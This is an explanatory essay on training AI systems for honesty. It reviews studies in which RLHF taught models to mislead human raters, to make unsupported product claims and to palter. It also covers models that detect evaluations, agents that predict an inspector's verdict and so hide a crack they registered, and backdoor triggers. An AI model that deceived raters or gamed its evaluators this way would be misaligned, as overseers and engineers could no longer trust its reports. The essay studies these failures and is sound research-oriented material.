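In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model's answers are hard to check. In their reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with a reward model that imitated human judgements. Then they gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and paid them twice as much for a correct decision.

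Training with a reward model based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies, raised the share of answers people accepted by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. People accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. With a reward model built for this task, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and the model was less likely to start by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

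Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no passage at all. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. It stayed close to chance when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes.

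Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, and did so without human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But the original experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. It is better evidence about cases where neither the model nor the rater has the information needed to settle the question, such as when an agent reports to an engineer on a weld that no sensor covers and the engineer has never seen. In those cases, training can improve the argument without improving the answer.

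In experiments by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, the assistant often did have the information. They used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a user asks for a particular feature, and wrote three versions of each. In one the cheapest product had the feature, in another it lacked it, and in the third the assistant had no data on it. They compared small Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. For one of these, Llama-3-8b, false or unsupported claims that the product had the feature became far more common:

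| What the assistant's data said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To test whether the model's beliefs had also changed, Liang and colleagues asked it the same questions in multiple-choice form and treated the probability of its answer as its credence. These credences changed little, while the model's claims diverged from them. The method measures only revealed belief, since a multiple-choice answer is still part of the model's output, but the results suggest that the training changed what the model said more than what it had registered.

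They summarise the gap in a "Bullshit Index",

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's credence in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. If the model asserts what it believes, r is near 1. If it systematically asserts the opposite, r is near −1. The index is close to 0 in both cases, because even a liar's assertions depend on what the liar believes. It is 1 when assertions are unrelated to credences, which matches Frankfurt's description of the bullshitter. Training raised the index by 0.285.

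The index can also rise when an agent becomes more optimistic without becoming indifferent. Suppose an agent's credences that various welds are sound are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it calls a weld sound whenever its credence is above 0.5. Then r is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If the agent lowers that threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although its credence still determines every report. Some of the increase that Liang and colleagues found may have come from a lower threshold for reporting good news.

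Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. An agent palters if it says that a weld "passed every inspection up to 2019" and leaves out that the weld failed one in 2020. An assessor who only checks whether each sentence is true would miss this. In the shopping experiment, training made paltering more common and nearly doubled its estimated harm to users' choices.

The training experiments used small models. Liang and colleagues tested some larger ones by changing only the prompt. When the prompt told the assistant to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, the share of answers with unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which are now old. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent evidence of deception by AI systems, and of flattery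 that encourages vulnerable users in dangerous plans. It also cites evidence that models can detect evaluations and change their behaviour, which makes any test of honesty harder to interpret.

### Passing automatic checks

Flattery doesn't affect the result when a program compares an answer with a stored one or runs code to see if it works. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

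A partial check gives a weaker result. In a programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest of a problem's tests, because people checking programs tend to write only a few simple tests. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. Some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and the code had become harder to read. Chandna and colleagues point out that the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

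For the inspection agent, a partial check might confirm that each load limit falls within the range the manual allows for that type of bridge. The agent could then earn full marks by always reporting the middle of the range.

Even a complete check of correctness ignores confidence, so it rewards guessing just as the usual tests do. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding only correct answers. The questions required it to combine several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. It answered 63% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an average Brier score of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same figures, since it would be wrong 37% of the time and the penalty for each error would be 1.

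### Scoring stated confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, minus the Brier penalty for its confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)².

Suppose the model's credence in its answer is p. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The Brier penalty in this expression equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as we saw when introducing the score, so the expected reward simplifies to

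p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual credence. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer is the one the model thinks most likely to be correct.

For example, if an agent has a credence of 0.70 that a bridge dates from 1961, answering "1961" with a reported confidence of 0.70 gives it an expected score of 0.49. Claiming certainty would reduce the expected score to 0.40. If the agent instead gave a year to which it assigned a credence of only 0.02, and reported that credence honestly, its expected score would be almost zero.

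Both parts of the reward are necessary. If developers used the Brier penalty alone, the honest answer "1961" would have an expected score of −0.21. The agent could do better by answering "1066" with a confidence of 0, which would be sure to avoid any penalty.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score adds ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong, so its penalties have no limit. With the point for correctness included, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in its best answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it gives that answer and reports its credence honestly. It would again score higher by answering "1066" with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with other proper scores if their penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

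They tested the trained models on the original task and on six other sets of questions, ranging from trivia to mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy, original task | Calibration error, original task | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
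| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the original task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets, training on correctness alone worsened calibration, while the new reward roughly halved the original error, to 0.21. That is still large, and on unfamiliar subjects the model sometimes gave rival answers confidences that added up to more than 1. Prompting the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

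The second model's good results show why calibration doesn't prove honesty. That model learnt to predict the first model's mistakes, so the confidence figures weren't the first model's own reports. The reward used by Damani and colleagues also depends only on how often answers are right. An agent could earn it by learning that 70% of its answers about old bridges are right, without using any information its internal states hold about the bridge in question.

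This reward also doesn't train an agent to stay silent. Because p² is never negative, the agent always does at least as well by answering as by staying silent, which earns 0. A designer who wants the agent to withhold doubtful answers has to set a threshold on its stated confidence.

### The crack that the inspector's camera misses

To reward an agent for being correct, someone must establish the correct answer. Suppose an inspector grades the agent's reports by looking through a camera. The agent receives the same pictures, plus strain gauge readings that mean little to the inspector. Weld 14 has a crack under fresh paint. The camera doesn't show the crack, but the gauge readings have led the agent to represent the weld as cracked.

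*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of how to train a model to report what it has registered. The paper's example is a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. If someone tampered with a camera so that everything looked fine, the model might register the tampering even though no picture showed it.

Training could produce an agent that reports its own belief about each weld, or one that predicts what the inspector will conclude:

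| Weld | Inspector's verdict | Agent that reports its belief | Agent that predicts the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No crack | No crack | No crack |
| Visible crack | Crack | Crack | Crack |
| Crack under fresh paint | No crack | Crack | No crack |

If training uses only the kinds of weld in the first two rows, the honest agent and the agent that predicts the inspector both earn full marks. Adding welds of the third kind makes things worse, because the inspector marks true reports about them wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training welds have cracks and the inspector misses 10 of them. An honest agent that never errs agrees with the inspector on 990 welds, while the agent that predicts the inspector agrees on all 1,000.

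Scoring confidence doesn't help if the inspector still decides what counts as correct. An agent might have a credence of 0.9 that weld 14 is cracked, but only 0.05 that the inspector will say so. Under the reward from the last experiment, its best report is "no crack" with a confidence of 0.95. The scoring rule elicits the agent's credence about the inspector's verdict, because that verdict determines the score.

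Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem formally. They represent the environment as a causal diagram that includes variables the evaluator can't observe, such as the crack. An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's actual value and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. They show that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. This suggests training for honesty by rewarding true answers.

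They then prove two results about why this may fail. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances predicts the evaluator instead of being honest. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may produce either the honest agent or the one that predicts the evaluator.

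The second result only establishes what may happen, so it rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show how likely honesty is. Real training methods also favour some agents over others with equal scores. An agent that predicts the inspector has to model both the inspector and the bridge, so a method that favoured simpler mechanisms might favour honesty. But an agent that ignored the gauges and classified the pictures would be even simpler than an honest one, and it would also miss the crack.

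The proof also assumes that the agent and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues note that without this assumption it may be hard to say what an honest answer is. If the agent tracks dark lines on steel and has no variable for "crack", neither "yes" nor "no" clearly reports its belief.

Engineers could remove many of the inspector's mistakes by cutting welds open during training, but they can't do this for every type of weld and every condition the agent will meet. Another response is to select agents partly by their internal states, which the proof about behaviour doesn't cover. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

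Wen and colleagues used a probe to look for errors in a model they had trained, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe from an earlier team had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model trained to write it whenever a trigger appeared. Errors that researchers plant may be easier to find than errors that arise in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues' model may also have had no representation of the correct answer for a probe to find.

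### Estimating what is true instead of what people say

Bengio and colleagues propose changing the training objective. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates how probable statements are. The predictor is meant to treat what people write as evidence rather than as text to imitate.

Before training, a program rewrites each source as a statement about who said what. The 1994 inspection report becomes "the 1994 report says that the bridge dates from 1962", which is true whatever the bridge's age. "The bridge dates from 1962" becomes a separate statement of unknown truth. The system must consider it as one possible explanation for what the report says. Another is that the inspector copied the date from the plaque. Only direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs enter the data as plain facts.

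Suppose the year is either 1958 or 1962, with equal prior credence in each, and a wrong source always gives the other year. The plaque gives 1962 and has an 80% chance of being right, so it favours that year by 4 to 1. Thirty reports copied from the plaque add no evidence. The signed drawings give 1958 and have a 98% chance of being right, so they favour that year by 49 to 1. The combined odds are 49 to 4 in favour of 1958, so the predictor should have a credence of 0.92 in that year. A text predictor trained on the same documents would favour 1962, because thirty of them give that year.

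Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answer. It would therefore get no reward for pleasing the county official by telling him 1965. Separate software withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

Bengio and colleagues also give an argument about safety. A predictor is dangerous in their sense if its use would cause serious harm despite that check. They consider harms that would require it to understate the danger in a coordinated way over many questions. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with any given level of training error, and C is the most that training could multiply this share, then

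probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for instance, the probability would be at most one in a million. They do not measure either number, but they argue that R is small because coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper adds these formal arguments. Scientist AI is still some way from a working system. The paper states what the program that rewrites the sources must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for achieving it. The claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computation.

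One objection is that the predictor may learn the wrong meaning for its plain statements. It could treat "weld 14 has a crack" as though it meant "an inspector would record a crack in weld 14", and this reading would fit much of the data equally well. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to systems like Scientist AI as well as to agents. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.)

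Bengio and colleagues reply that direct measurements give the plain statements a meaning independent of what people say. They also expect a single fact to explain many sources more simply than a separate account of each author would. The system must also put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons whose probabilities don't fit together. But they say their assumptions about how meaning carries over to new subjects need empirical support. They also accept that the system might have internal states it can't express in words, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge isn't fully solved. They argue that their safety result doesn't need a full solution, but an engineer who wants to know about the crack under the paint needs a solution that works at least for that crack.

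The design also depends on what counts as a direct measurement. If a sensor is stuck on "crack" and the data record "weld 14 has a crack", the predictor takes a falsehood as fact. If the data instead record that the sensor reported a crack, the predictor can allow for the possibility that the sensor is broken. Even a perfect predictor only estimates what the data support. If nobody has ever inspected the underside of the deck, it may give a low probability to corrosion that is there.

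### What to infer from the objective, and what to test

An assessor can work out from the training objective which faults training could not have corrected. If an inspector graded the agent from camera pictures, training could not have corrected a habit of ignoring cracks that the camera misses. The assessor can't infer that the agent has this habit, because an honest agent would have earned the same marks. A good objective also doesn't show that training succeeded. The reward that Damani and colleagues used makes reporting confidence honestly the best policy, yet their model was still badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

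To find out which agent the training produced, the assessor needs to test it on welds that the inspector would misjudge. Some should have cracks that an ultrasonic scan has found but the camera doesn't show. Others should be sound but have scratches that the inspector would mistake for cracks. An agent that predicts the inspector's judgment will get both kinds wrong, and one that reports a crack in every weld will get the second kind wrong.

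An agent that leaves a crack out of its report isn't necessarily dishonest, because it may not have registered the crack. The assessor should first check whether the gauge readings are enough to reveal the crack, perhaps by giving a specialist the readings without the pictures. If they are, a probe or the agent's repair orders may show whether the agent registered the crack but didn't report it.

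Suppose the agent correctly reports all 50 hidden cracks in such a test. An agent that misses 6% of such cracks would still have about a 5% chance of reporting all 50, since 0.94⁵⁰ = 0.045, so the test can't rule out a small rate of error. The result is also weak evidence about how the agent would perform on kinds of weld that the test didn't include.

The assessor should keep these welds out of training. If developers retrain the agent until it passes, it may learn to predict what the ultrasonic scan will show, and the test will no longer reveal what the agent reports about a crack that the scan misses. Models can sometimes detect an evaluation, so the assessor should also mix the test welds into a routine inspection, with file names and requests in the same style as the rest.

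## Writing the norms down, and where other values limit them

An assessor who finds that an agent left a crack out of its report needs a written standard to judge the omission by. Developers and governments have begun to publish such standards, and an inspection agent that uses a commercial language model could fall under more than one.

### Three written standards

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. A Claude model should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, so an honest mistake doesn't break the rule. Anthropic also sets a standard for belief, because it regards honesty as partly the practice of "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". The model should calibrate its uncertainty to the evidence, even if that puts it at odds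 with official scientific or government bodies, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

Anthropic forbids misleading people with technically true statements or giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. "Performing broadly as expected" would break the rule against vague answers if the agent had a clearer view and was trying not to upset the county. The honesty rules don't cover statements that both sides understand are not the model's own view, as when an engineer asks it to write a contractor's best case.

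An assessor can check a model's calibration against welds that engineers have cut open, but checking its sincerity requires evidence of what it believes. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but accepts that rules make violations easier to identify. It promises to report departures from the constitution in its system cards, the documents that describe its tests of each model. Some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a county should ask whether its agent uses one of them.

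*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec mainly governs what a model says and does. When OpenAI announced an earlier edition, it explained that the company's instructions come first, then developers', then users'. Most of the document is defaults that developers and users can override. An assessor therefore needs to see every instruction the agent was given, because an answer without caveats might be a failure, or the agent might be following a developer's request to leave them out.

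The first edition, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge, because different scores that fit it can favor different answers. Suppose the first three outcomes are worth 1, 0.7 and 0 points, and the agent's credence that a bridge dates from 1961 is 0.70. If a hedged error loses 1 point and a confident one loses 3, the agent should hedge, because its expected score is 0.19 with a hedge and −0.20 without. If the errors lose only 0.2 and 0.4 points, it should state the date without hedging, for an expected score of 0.58 rather than 0.43.

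A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle requires ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. It also told them to obtain a way for users to report bad answers, and documentation from vendors, which can show what a vendor tested but not whether a particular answer is true.

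The order governs an agent's answers, not its beliefs, so an answer can meet either the order or Anthropic's standard while violating the other. Suppose a sensor is stuck on "crack" and the agent sincerely reports a crack in a sound weld. The report meets Anthropic's standard of truthfulness, but it is false, which the order's wording doesn't allow. Suppose instead that the agent believes a weld is sound but reports a crack to win work for a contractor, and the weld does have a crack. The report is true, but Anthropic would count it as a lie.

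They also treat uncertainty differently. The order ties it to the state of the information, so an agent should mention that the plaque and the drawings disagree even if it is 99% sure of 1958. Anthropic ties it to the model's own confidence, so an agent that could barely read a blurred scan should hedge even if the records themselves are complete. An engineer would want to hear about both. (Loi's proposed constitution concentrates instead on how an agent weighs its sources.)

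### Competence and virtuous conduct

Marchal and colleagues propose standards for agents from any developer. An agent should demonstrate competence, make claims that others can refute, and behave as an intellectually virtuous person would.

Before wide deployment, experts would test whether the agent reaches an agreed level of competence in its field. Where experts disagree, the agent should distinguish fact, inference, opinion and speculation, and be able to explain the disagreement. For example, engineers might disagree about how long a girder will last because they lack data or because they interpret the same data differently.

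An agent also has to stay competent as facts change. In an example from Marchal and colleagues, an agent that learns there is a new pope must update its beliefs about the Catholic Church's positions. Likewise, an inspection agent should revise its estimate of the load on the girders when it learns that a crew has replaced the concrete deck with a lighter steel one. It should also assess the other agents that supply its information and warn users when a signature or record is missing from the chain.

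The virtues they list are truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise beliefs. They judge these virtues by the agent's conduct, regardless of its internal states.

They say that present agents don't fully meet it, because their pursuit of accuracy is "largely instrumental". For instance, an agent may check that a citation exists only because its training rewarded factual answers. It also doesn't question its own conclusions unless prompted.

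An instrumental motive for accuracy isn't necessarily a fault. An engineer may check her calculations carefully because she wants to keep her job. If only conduct counts, the motive matters only where it changes conduct, as it would where accuracy is no longer rewarded. An agent rewarded for citing real documents might check that a drawing exists but not that it supports the date it is cited for. An assessor can test for this by giving the agent a genuine drawing of the wrong bridge.

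The evidence for the claim is also mixed. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2023 study for the view that models generally can't correct themselves without outside feedback. But they also describe newer research agents that compare sources, check their own intermediate reasoning and change their plans when they find a conflict.

Marchal and colleagues admit several limits to their proposals. Users may ignore a long explanation, or trust a system more just because it gave one. An engineer who wants a load limit may resent an agent that prompts her to consider other views. If people lose skills by relying on agents, the loss may take years to appear, and nobody yet knows how to measure the health of a society's shared knowledge. Signed records of who produced a claim don't show that the claim is true. They work well only if most developers adopt them, and governments could use them for surveillance.

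### Wronging someone by a belief

These standards mostly require an agent to follow the truth and the evidence. Some philosophers think morality also limits what we may believe about other people. According to Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, we can wrong someone just by holding a belief about them, even if we never act on it or reveal it. They call this doxastic wronging. They argue that we owe someone an apology only if we have wronged them, and that we seem to owe one for a prejudiced belief we kept to ourselves.

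Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, ask whether machines can do this too. They focus mainly on profiling, or forming beliefs about individuals from generalisations about groups. They discuss COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a White man whose record included two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery.

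Both authors think a longer sentence based on that score would wrong Borden. One thinks that forming the score was already a wrong, but the other doesn't find this intuitive if nobody acts on the score or learns of it. They acknowledge that the arguments for doxastic wronging rest mainly on such intuitions.

Someone who thinks the harm lies in actions rather than beliefs can explain the apology differently. We may apologise for a hidden prejudice because it probably affected how we treated the person, or because we were careless with the evidence. But a court's sentence isn't the only action that can do harm. A program's estimate usually goes into a file where others can use it, and storing and releasing it are also actions. Ma and Valton hold that, for now, responsibility generally lies with the people who design or deploy the system.

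Some profiling is bad reasoning, and correcting it requires no moral limit on belief. Suppose two welders, Ana and Ben, each made 100 welds, four of them faulty. Inspectors distrust Ana because she trained abroad, so they check all her welds but only a quarter of Ben's. They find four faults in hers and one in his. An agent that ranks welders by the number of faults found will rate Ana four times as bad as Ben. It should have compared faults per weld inspected, which is 4% for both.

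The harder cases are those where the evidence does support the belief. Suppose a program rates defendants as high or low risk, and in each of two groups 60% of those it rates high and 10% of those it rates low go on to reoffend. The ratings are equally well calibrated for both groups. If half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, the program must be rating 80% of A and 20% of B as high risk:

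| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rated high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of those who don't reoffend that the program rates high risk | 64% | 10% |

Although the ratings are calibrated, people in group A who will never reoffend are more than six times as likely to get a high rating as their counterparts in the other group. Better calibration can't settle whether that is fair. The developers could lower the estimates for group A, but that would make the estimates less accurate. A court could instead stop detaining people because of a rating alone, which would leave the estimates unchanged and let others examine the moral choice.

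Morality can also limit which questions an agent asks. A county might keep welders' nationality out of its records and tell the agent not to estimate it. The agent would then have fewer beliefs about Ana, but it would not have to believe anything against its evidence.

Ma and Valton also suggest that machines might owe people certain beliefs. A program that screens reports of abuse might have to give more credence to the alleged victim, or require less evidence before believing them. Giving such testimony more credence corrects an error if past assessors undervalued it. Otherwise, it makes the program's estimate too high, and it would be better to keep the estimate accurate and have social workers respond at a lower level of risk.

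### Whether higher stakes require more evidence

Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect a belief's epistemic status, such as whether it is justified or counts as knowledge. Pragmatic encroachment is the same view about practical considerations. On a popular version of both, a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake. Ma and Valton think a program should need more or better tests to give a 75% probability that a patient has a deadly cancer than to give the same probability of flu. Purists reply that only considerations that bear on whether a belief is true can affect its epistemic status.

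Suppose the inspection agent has a credence of 0.95 that weld 14 is sound. Closing a lane over a sound weld costs 1 unit, and leaving it open over a cracked one costs C. Leaving it open has the lower expected cost when the agent's credence is above

C / (1 + C).

If only cyclists use the lane and C is 9, the threshold is 0.90 and the lane can stay open. If a loaded crane is coming and C is 99, the threshold is 0.99 and the county should close it. Encroachers could say that the agent knows the weld is sound in the first case but not in the second. A purist would say that the agent's credence is 0.95 in both and only the decision changes.

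The purist can also explain why high stakes seem to call for more evidence, because higher stakes are a reason to investigate further whether or not they affect the belief the agent already has. Without a scan, the county's best choice for the cyclists is to leave the lane open, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Its best choice for the crane is to close the lane, at an expected cost of 0.95. A perfect scan would remove these costs, so it is worth up to 0.45 for the cyclists and up to 0.95 for the crane.

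The purist's approach has a practical advantage for designers because any program that reads a credence of 0.95 can apply its own threshold.

It also avoids a mistake about which belief needs more evidence. When the crane is coming, the agent needs a credence of 0.99 to treat the weld as sound, but any credence above 0.01 that there is a crack is enough to close the lane. So higher stakes raise the evidence required for one action and lower it for the other.

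Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, proposes different epistemic standards for different actions. Her hypothetical drone may navigate and classify camera images on the basis of rational belief, which can fall short of knowledge. Before it targets anyone with lethal force, it must have what Ernest Sosa calls reflective knowledge: a belief that is true because of the thinker's competence, and some understanding of how the belief came about. It would also need human input and control. Devitt offers these standards as a guide to design and legal review, not as an ethical case for or against such weapons.

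Devitt also gives a military Gettier case. A soldier in a tank is aiming at a building when a normally reliable data feed warns her that civilians are in front of it. An enemy faked the warning, but civilians happen to be there.

The case shows a problem with making knowledge a condition for action. Neither the soldier nor a drone in her position could tell that they lacked knowledge, so neither could follow the instruction "act only if you know". Designers have to replace it with conditions that a system can check. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own cameras, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses contact and has only its cameras, it may have to withdraw. A similar rule could stop an inspection agent from ever clearing a bridge for a crane based on a single sensor.

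Devitt expects people to require far more competence from an autonomous weapon than from a human operator, because hundreds or thousands of units could repeat one error. Repetition alone doesn't increase the expected number of errors. If 1,000 inspectors each judge one bridge, with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, we should expect ten mistakes. If 1,000 copies of one agent judge the bridges instead, and share a flaw that has a 1% chance of making them all wrong, the expected number is also ten. But the shared flaw could make every judgment wrong, which is practically impossible with independent inspectors. That risk is a good reason to demand more competence from the agent, or to have a different system check some of its bridges.

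### Who should set the standards

People disagree about standards of evidence, so someone has to decide which ones an agent will follow. Marchal and colleagues describe a shared body of verifiable knowledge as a public good and suggest that protecting it from false material might require central moderation. They also want the public to have a say in how much error is acceptable before agents work alone in fields such as medicine and law. Common minimum standards would stop a contractor from choosing whichever inspection agent is easiest to satisfy.

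Ma and Valton accept that central moderation is difficult because standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures. They point out that developers train and test the largest language models mainly in English. They draw on the philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that the language we speak shapes concepts such as truth and belief, and that English-speaking philosophers could learn about truth from Akan, a West African language. The general idea that language shapes thought is controversial, as they note. A less controversial worry is that a central authority's mistakes would reach every agent. Anthropic has a similar concern about its own influence, and because Claude talks to so many people, it wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and making everyone's opinions more alike.

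The American order, which names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, illustrates the dispute over central control. Supporters can argue that a government may specify what it buys, and that public services shouldn't use systems with a built-in political slant. Critics can reply that officials who decide which judgements are ideological may apply their own ideology. The agency that buys a model also judges whether it complies, so it has an interest in the verdict if the model contradicts the agency's figures for its bridges. An outside test against measured results would be fairer.

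One alternative is a market in which users choose between models with different approaches to evidence. Marchal and colleagues say this would require clear labels, independent tests and auditable standards. Somebody must set those standards, so the market would still need common rules. Marchal and colleagues suggest agreeing at least on procedures. The systems should be transparent, accountable and open to revision, and no single body should own them. Communities should have a say in how the systems represent their data and ways of knowing.

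Suppose older people in a riverside village say that a flood once reached the deck of the bridge, but under the county's manual only gauge records count, and those begin in 1970. A central rule might exclude the villagers' testimony, which a plural rule would admit as evidence. An engineer can look for silt on top of the piers, and if she finds it, both sides have reason to accept that the flood happened. If the silt has washed away, someone must still decide how much evidence is enough to close the bridge. That depends partly on how much harm each possible mistake would do. The villagers would suffer much of that harm, which gives them a claim to take part in the decision.
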